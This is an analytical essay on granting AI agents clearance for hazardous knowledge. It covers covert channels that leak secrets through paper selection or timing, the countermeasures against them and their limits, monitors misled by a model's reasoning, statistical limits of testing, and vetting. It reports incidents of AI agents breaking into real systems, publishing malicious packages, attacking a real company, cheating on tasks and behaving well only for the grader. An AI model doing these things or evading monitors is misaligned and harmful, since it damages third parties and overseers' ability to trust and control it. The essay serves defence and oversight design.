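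*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that detected and prevented this kind of transfer without harming the student's performance on its task. The researchers tested it on preferences for animals, so it may not work as well for skills. Under Denning's lattice, a cleared agent's outputs keep its label, so a safer rule is for the provider not to train an uncleared model on them, however harmless they look. The provider would lose a lot of useful training data, since cleared specialists probably produce some of the best examples of scientific work.

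### Countermeasures and their costs

Fixed formats leave an agent fewer choices. If the Friday summary were a form with five fields and eight options in each, it could carry at most 5 × 3 = 15 bits a week, or 780 bits a year. That is still enough for three encryption keys, but little more than 1% of the technical protocol. The summary would also be much less useful to the public, with no explanation of any finding. FIDES uses fixed formats more selectively, for answers from its quarantined model. Costa and colleagues report that its methods for hiding and revealing data reduced performance by 6.3% even with the policy checks switched off.

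A second model can rewrite the summary in its own words, which keeps it readable and removes the agent's phrasing, but the agent's choice of subject remains. If the agent picks 10 papers to cover out of 20 suitable ones, there are 184,756 possible selections, so the choice can carry about 17 bits however the second model rewrites the summary. Rewriting can also introduce errors, which is a serious drawback for scientific text.

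*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that combines rewriting with limits on timing and a budget of suspicious bits for each destination. With settings chosen to leave legitimate messages alone, the system removed an average of 60.2% of the capacity of the text channels tested. With every control on, it removed all of that capacity, but those controls can also alter or block ordinary tables, code and attachments. The tests used channels that Metere had built, so they don't show how the system would handle an unfamiliar one. Metere also accepts that an agent can always convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

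Batching deals with the timing channel by holding messages and releasing them on a fixed schedule. In Metere's tests, rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the channel open, while sending at a constant pace closed it. Batching suits a weekly summary, which can wait. It would irritate staff who ask the agent questions all day, though the laboratory could limit it to messages that leave the building.

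Separate instances and wiped memory keep secrets away from the agent that communicates with outsiders. The laboratory could start a new instance for every public task, with no notes from earlier work and no files or cache shared with the restricted agent. Lampson's rule that a confined program must forget everything between calls has the same purpose. But the new public instance would have to reread everything each week, without guidance from the laboratory's restricted work.

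### Agents that never had the knowledge

The countermeasures limit how fast a secret can leak, but removal can make that limit unnecessary. If a model never learned a dangerous method, and the agent running on it has not read or worked out the method, the agent can't reveal it through any channel. The provider then doesn't have to find every channel or estimate how much each can carry.

This advantage depends on the knowledge being absent from the weights, which is more likely after careful data filtering than after unlearning. It also doesn't extend to secrets that the agent reads at run time. If the laboratory gives a filtered model a restricted report, the report's contents could leak through any covert channel.

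The laboratory could therefore run its public agent on a filtered model with a fresh context, and keep the knowledgeable model for cleared staff. It would still need to keep the two agents apart. If the restricted agent chooses the 10 papers that the public agent covers each week, it can still pass along 17 bits a week, which is enough to identify the missing setting in a protocol.

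## Evidence for promoting an agent to a higher tier

If the laboratory keeps its public agent away from restricted reports, another agent still has to read them, and the provider needs a reason to trust that agent as well as the staff who use it. This is already a practical problem. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) describes AI models with authorised access to classified documents and restricted networks in US national security work.

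### What the clearance applies to

The provider should clear a specific configuration, since a clearance for "the literature agent" would be too vague. A configuration is one version of a model with a particular set of tools, memory, standing instructions and operator (whoever runs it).

A clearance earned by one version of a model can be a poor guide to another version, even when the two look alike. In its September 2026 assessment of break-ins by its models, Anthropic says it trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, only one of which had practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. The version without that practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version. The company now thinks that removing the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed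 to Mythos 5 being unusually misaligned.

An agent's behavior also depends on its instructions and memory. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* found that older models were quite sensitive to simple changes in a prompt. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, let some agents see that a teammate had cheated on a task and that the work had been accepted. On a new problem, 70% of those agents cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. So something in an agent's memory can change its conduct on an unrelated task.

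Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, advise companies to reassess an agent after any change in its capabilities, tools or setting. For access to hazardous knowledge, a reasonable version of that rule might look like this:

| Change | Effect on the clearance |
|---|---|
| New model version, or any further training | Void; repeat every test |
| New tool, or access to a new network | Void; repeat the tests of conduct and controls |
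| New standing instructions | Suspended until the agent passes the conduct tests again |
| Notes imported from another agent | Void unless the operator deletes the notes |
| New operator | Suspended until the provider has vetted the operator |
| Weaker monitoring | Void, because the case for promotion relied on it |
| More documents with labels already covered | None |

Following the first row would be expensive, since developers replace their models every few months. Current practice is looser. Each tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program includes "new models moving forward", so a customer's approval can carry over to a model that didn't exist when the customer applied. That is sensible for the part of the clearance that covers the customer, but the part that covers the agent then depends on whatever testing Anthropic does before release.

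### The lower of two clearances

A session should get no more than both the user and the agent are cleared for. If ⊗ means the lower of two levels together with the compartments that both labels share, then

clearance(session) = clearance(user) ⊗ clearance(agent)

Suppose a virologist is cleared for (restricted, {virology}) and the agent for (restricted, {virology, cyber}). The session gets (restricted, {virology}). If the virologist switches to an uncleared agent, the session gets (public, {}), even though the virologist may read more alone.

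The rule covers the user as well as the agent because otherwise anyone could ask a cleared agent for material they aren't allowed to see, and the agent would be a confused deputy. It covers the agent because even an honest virologist could hand a restricted report to an agent that follows instructions hidden in the next preprint it opens.

Keeping the report from the agent can be worth the delay even when the virologist can already read it, because the agent may also run code, query outside websites and follow instructions in strangers' documents. A person who reads a report doesn't usually do those things as well. The agent's half of the rule guards against harm that the user never intended. It doesn't stop a user from pasting restricted text into another chatbot.

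In *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026) consider an AI assistant that can read notes from a top-secret briefing. An analyst with only secret clearance asks it for a summary, but only some lines of the notes have classification markings. In the answer they treat as correct, the assistant summarises only the lines marked secret or below, proposes labels for the unmarked lines, and leaves a human to confirm them. To enforce this, they would remove the assistant's permission to edit the notes or to summarise unmarked lines.

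This is better than trusting the assistant's judgement, but the assistant has still read the top-secret lines before it writes to the analyst. Under the labelling rules in FIDES, its summary would be top secret too. Under the joint rule, an assistant working for a reviewer with top-secret clearance would propose the labels. A separate session, limited to secret material, would then receive and summarise only the permitted lines. The analyst would have to wait for the reviewer, which might take days in a busy office.

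When agents pass work to each other, the session's clearance should be the lowest held by any agent that will see the material. Liu and colleagues' framework applies the same caution to risk, giving a group of agents the highest risk rating of any member.

### Four claims and their evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for things like nuclear plants. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments for advanced AI into four kinds: the system is unable to do serious harm, controls would stop it, it is trustworthy, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. Promotion gives up most of the argument from inability, because the provider is handing over the hazardous knowledge on purpose. The case for promotion therefore has to establish four claims:

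- The task requires the knowledge.
- The agent handles labelled material correctly.
- The agent stays within its bounds under pressure.
- If it doesn't, the surrounding controls limit the harm.

The provider can test whether the task requires the knowledge by having the agent attempt it without that knowledge. Suppose the laboratory reruns 200 old requests with an agent that sees only public papers. The agent completes 170, and 26 of the 30 failures occur because it lacks reports that are all in one folder. This is a good argument for giving the agent access to that folder, but not to the whole virology tier. Pistillo and colleagues suggest a similar exercise for permissions. They list what an agent would need for the right action and for each wrong one, then remove anything needed only for the wrong actions. Their method starts from an agent's mistakes on a benchmark, so it can miss a danger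 that the benchmark doesn't cover.

To test how an agent handles labels, testers can plant harmless dummy reports that contain unique phrases, then search everything the agent sends out for those phrases. The tests should include unmarked pages, conflicting labels and requests from people cleared for the wrong compartment. If software enforces the labels, this mostly tests the software, but the agent's own judgement still matters when it proposes a label or prepares a text for declassification. A search for exact phrases will miss paraphrases and covert channels, so a clean result rules out only the most obvious leaks.

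Testing conduct under pressure takes more imagination, because an agent with a clear, achievable task has little reason to overstep. The tests need impossible tasks, broken tools, unclear permissions and hidden instructions. Anthropic's models broke into real systems when a security exercise had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Anthropic had never tested them under such conditions, and has since added a test that does.

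Testers should assume that the agent misbehaves when they test the controls. They can replace it with a model instructed to leak the dummy reports and count what gets out. The claim that the controls work should carry the most weight, since it doesn't depend on predicting the agent's conduct.

The failure rates of an agent and its monitor can be multiplied together only if the monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. In that case, if an agent oversteps in one session in 1,000 and a monitor misses one attempt in 100, harm should follow in one session in 100,000. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 break-in to one of its monitors, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, and this misled the monitor too. When the researchers hid the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. With a different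 model, the reasoning helped, and the monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the actions. A provider should probably run such a monitor both with and without the reasoning.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

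(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean trials | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed for a bound of one in 10,000 from about 30,000 to about 47,000.

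A failure rate of one in 10,000 sessions may be too high. If the literature agent runs 10,000 sessions a year, it would fail once a year on average. The laboratory could tolerate that if the failure were a misfiled abstract, but not if it were the release of a method for making a virus deadlier.

Published tests of conduct are far smaller. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan, a security company, runs each variant of its scenarios five times. Five clean runs of one variant can't rule out a failure rate of 45% on that variant. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because 3/n is a poor approximation for so few trials.) Five runs per variant are enough to compare models across many scenarios, which is how Gray Swan uses them, but far too few to support a clearance.

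The bound also assumes that every failure gets noticed. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained a fourth incident, from January. If reviewers catch only a fraction d of failures, the bound becomes

3 ÷ (n × d)

With half of all failures caught, a bound of one in 10,000 needs 60,000 apparently clean trials instead of 30,000.

The bound is also weaker against attackers, because it describes the average over inputs like those in the test, while an attacker searches for an input that works. If one wording in 10,000 makes the agent leak, an attacker who finds it once can reuse it.

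Trials of the same agent are rarely independent either. Thirty thousand trials might consist of 300 scenarios with 100 runs each, and an agent that behaves well in one run of a scenario will probably do so in the next. Statisticians use a rough correction for clustered data like this:

effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of runs in each scenario and r is the correlation between them. With r = 0.5, the 30,000 trials are worth about 594, and the bound rises to about one in 200. More scenarios would help much more than more repeats.

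Copies of an agent share the same flaws, so testing a thousand copies does not provide a thousand independent pieces of evidence about its reliability. Copies can also influence each other. In Vaid's experiments with 20,111 agents, those that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Clean trials of an agent on its own are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in a team.

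Finally, real work may include situations that the test left out. If a fraction q of sessions are of some untested kind, nothing in the test limits the failures there, so

failure rate ≤ (1 − q) × 3/n + q

If 1% of sessions are unlike anything in the test, even a million clean trials can't lower the upper bound on the failure rate much below 1%. The only remedies are to broaden the tests and to use controls that work in unexpected situations.

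### What good conduct at a low tier predicts

Leading models now differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* runs agents through 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat to complete an ordinary task. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. Across all scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

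A bad record is decent evidence against promoting an agent. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that a model that cheats when little is at stake will be a bigger problem when more is. Anthropic found some experimental support for this when it simulated part of an attack that OpenAI agents had carried out on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. None of eight production models repeated the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat repeated it in 38% of runs.

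A good record is much weaker evidence for promotion than a bad record is against it, partly because an agent's conduct varies so much from one test to another. Anthropic built two tests from the summer's incidents. One is a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules, and the other is an ordinary coding task that can't be finished without leaving the sandbox, the closed environment the agent runs in.

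| Model | Did something severely harmful in the hacking exercise (%) | Tried to leave the sandbox (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

An agent's rate of misconduct means little without a description of the task. Mythos 5.1 did well enough in the sandbox test to look ready for promotion, but it did something severely harmful in a third of its runs in the hacking exercise. Opus 4.6 did best of these five in the hacking exercise and second worst in the sandbox test. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding by the evaluation group METR that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a coding benchmark.

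The figures for the hacking exercise are probably higher than the rates in ordinary use. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the models did severe harm only after writing, correctly, that the environment or the people in it were fake.

In the real incidents, a contractor's exercises told Claude models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the live internet. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. One of those systems leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe. The company found no attempt at concealment in these incidents, but concealment can't be ruled out in general. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of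 agents knowingly acting against their users' intentions, 25 of which involve both overreach and deception.

Configuration errors don't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions even though the testers had given it internet access on purpose.

### Agents that behave well for the grader

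Reinforcement learning gives a deeper reason to discount a clean record. An automated grader scores a model's work, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model might learn to do what its developer wants or what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, no test of behaviour can distinguish which one the model learned.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, worked with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in training:

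1. They wrote thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
2. They wrote a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.
4. They gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise.

A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time after training on documents that described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time after training on documents that described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So during training, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it expected the grader to reward. The researchers put the grader's preference in training documents because models can recognise a preference stated in the prompt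 as a test and adjust their behaviour.

The result shows that a model's good conduct can depend on its beliefs about the grader, but it doesn't estimate how often a released model breaks promises, because these versions of o3 had no safety training. Promotion to a higher tier may well change those beliefs. Staff check the literature agent's work at the public tier and can compare it with the papers, whereas fewer people may read its work at the restricted tier, where it may also have ways to affect the monitor.

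A long record of passing graded trials does little to show that an agent will behave well when it doesn't expect to be graded. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an agent is sound and never fails, a 10% chance that it is careless and fails once in 1,000 trials, and a 10% chance that it behaves perfectly only when it expects to be graded. If it then completes 30,000 graded trials without a failure, it is almost certainly not careless. But the other two kinds of agent would both pass every trial, so the chance that it is sound rises to about 89%, and the chance that it behaves well only for the grader rises to about 11%.

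Better evidence comes from changing one fact and seeing whether the agent's conduct changes. Anthropic did this with the Claude Opus 4.7 incident, in which the model attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the original transcript, the model acted against the company about 69% of the time. The rate was almost the same (67%) when Anthropic added a registration record showing that the company was a long-established business. A banner on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. The provider of an agent like this should state plainly what the agent may access. Mythos 5 was less responsive. Clearer signs that its surroundings were real hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

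### Comparison with security clearances for people

Organisations have long had to decide which people to trust with secrets. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that an AI system with tasks, access and discretion is in a position like an insider's, although it doesn't betray anyone for money or ego.

US officials judge applicants for a security clearance against 13 adjudicative guidelines. Several, such as those on debt, alcohol and drug use, have no sensible equivalent for an agent. The guidelines on handling protected information and using computer systems carry over almost unchanged, and the one on foreign influence roughly corresponds to asking who trained the model and who controls its tools. Officials should also resolve doubts in favour of national security. Applied to agents, this principle means that the provider has to make the case for promotion, and that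 promotion can be refused without proof that the agent is dangerous.

Human vetting also depends on the job. RAND, a research organisation, distinguishes security clearances from eligibility for "public trust" positions, whose holders see no classified information but could still harm the public through misconduct. The laboratory's public agent is similar, since it reads nothing restricted but publishes in the laboratory's name. It needs its own assessment, one that emphasises accuracy and hidden instructions more than secrecy.

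The US government has been replacing periodic reinvestigations of cleared staff with continuous vetting, which relies on regular automated checks of criminal and other records. *Transforming Security Clearance Policy* (Aftergood, 2021) reports that more than two million people had been enrolled by early 2021. Continuous vetting suits agents well because a provider can log every action an agent takes. But the checks have to work. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2025) found that over 60% of the data it reviewed on the clearance process, covering matters such as how long decisions take, were unreliable. Officials would therefore have trouble measuring how well the system performs, though the finding doesn't mean they cleared the wrong people.

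Agents are in some ways easier to vet than people. Unlike an investigator vetting a job applicant, a provider can put an agent through the same temptation 30,000 times, replay an incident with one fact changed, and wipe the agent's memory afterwards.

Interviews work less well for agents. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to enter the real company's system, the model said yes 75% of the time. When asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company, the model conceded every time that it had none. Follow-up questions are clearly worth asking, but an agent's own account is weak evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of ability. In the institute's hacking tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next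 Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When users challenged the cheating, the models called it wrong in fewer than half of their replies, according to CyberScoop.

Nobody has shown that the threat of punishment deters AI agents as it does people with security clearances. A cleared employee who leaks a secret may lose a career or go to prison, and that prospect keeps some people honest even when no one is watching. The threat of losing access might influence an agent too, but it could just as easily teach the agent to hide its mistakes.

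Copying agents also weakens another old safeguard, two-person integrity, under which nobody works alone in the most sensitive areas. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting advanced AI, sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each, and includes two-person integrity at the highest. Two copies of one model wouldn't serve the rule's purpose, because whatever misleads one will probably mislead the other. A person or an unrelated model would make a better partner. Even a separate reviewer doesn't always stop cheating. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents copied a teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had rejected it.

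### Trial periods, expiry and revocation

A sensible promotion starts with a trial. The agent might first work only with dummy reports, then read a few real ones with no way to send anything out, and have a person approve each reply. If the laboratory runs 40 sessions a working day, a three-month trial gives about 2,500 sessions. If none of them fails, the failure rate is probably below about one in 800. The trial is long enough to catch a careless agent but not a rare failure, so the controls should stay in place when it ends. The agent may also recognise the dummy reports as a test, particularly if they all look alike.

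The clearance should expire on a fixed date or when the agent's configuration changes, whichever comes first. The date matters because attackers learn new methods even if the agent stays the same. It also makes someone check whether the task still requires the knowledge. Six months might be reasonable for a model that the provider keeps that long. Renewal should use fresh scenarios, since the old ones may be in a newer model's training data.

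Revocation has to be fast and cover more than new sessions. The provider needs to end sessions already in progress, cancel the agent's capability tokens and recall any work it has passed to other agents. If the fault is in the model, the provider should suspend every copy of that version. Hundreds of laboratories could then lose their agents on the same afternoon, a much bigger disruption than suspending one employee, and some would press the provider to delay. The provider can reduce that pressure by keeping an older cleared version ready, or by being able to demote the agent without shutting it down, for example by deleting its virology module.

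An agent that loses its clearance may still have restricted material in its notes. Suppose the provider revokes the literature agent's virology clearance on Wednesday but leaves its notes in place. On Thursday the agent can still read the summaries it wrote on Monday. Notes therefore need to keep their labels, and the software should check the agent's current clearance each time it loads them. The laboratory can then pass the notes to a cleared successor without losing the work. It should inspect them first, because notes from an agent that lost its clearance for misconduct may contain false findings, hidden instructions or examples of cheating that the successor would copy.

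Caches, search indexes and other agents' notes may contain the same material, and the provider can find it there only if the copies kept their labels. Fine-tuning is harder to undo. If the provider has trained the model on the agent's restricted sessions, deleting the notes does not remove what the model learned, and unlearning may only hide it. The safe course is to restore the weights from before that training, which is possible only if the provider kept them.
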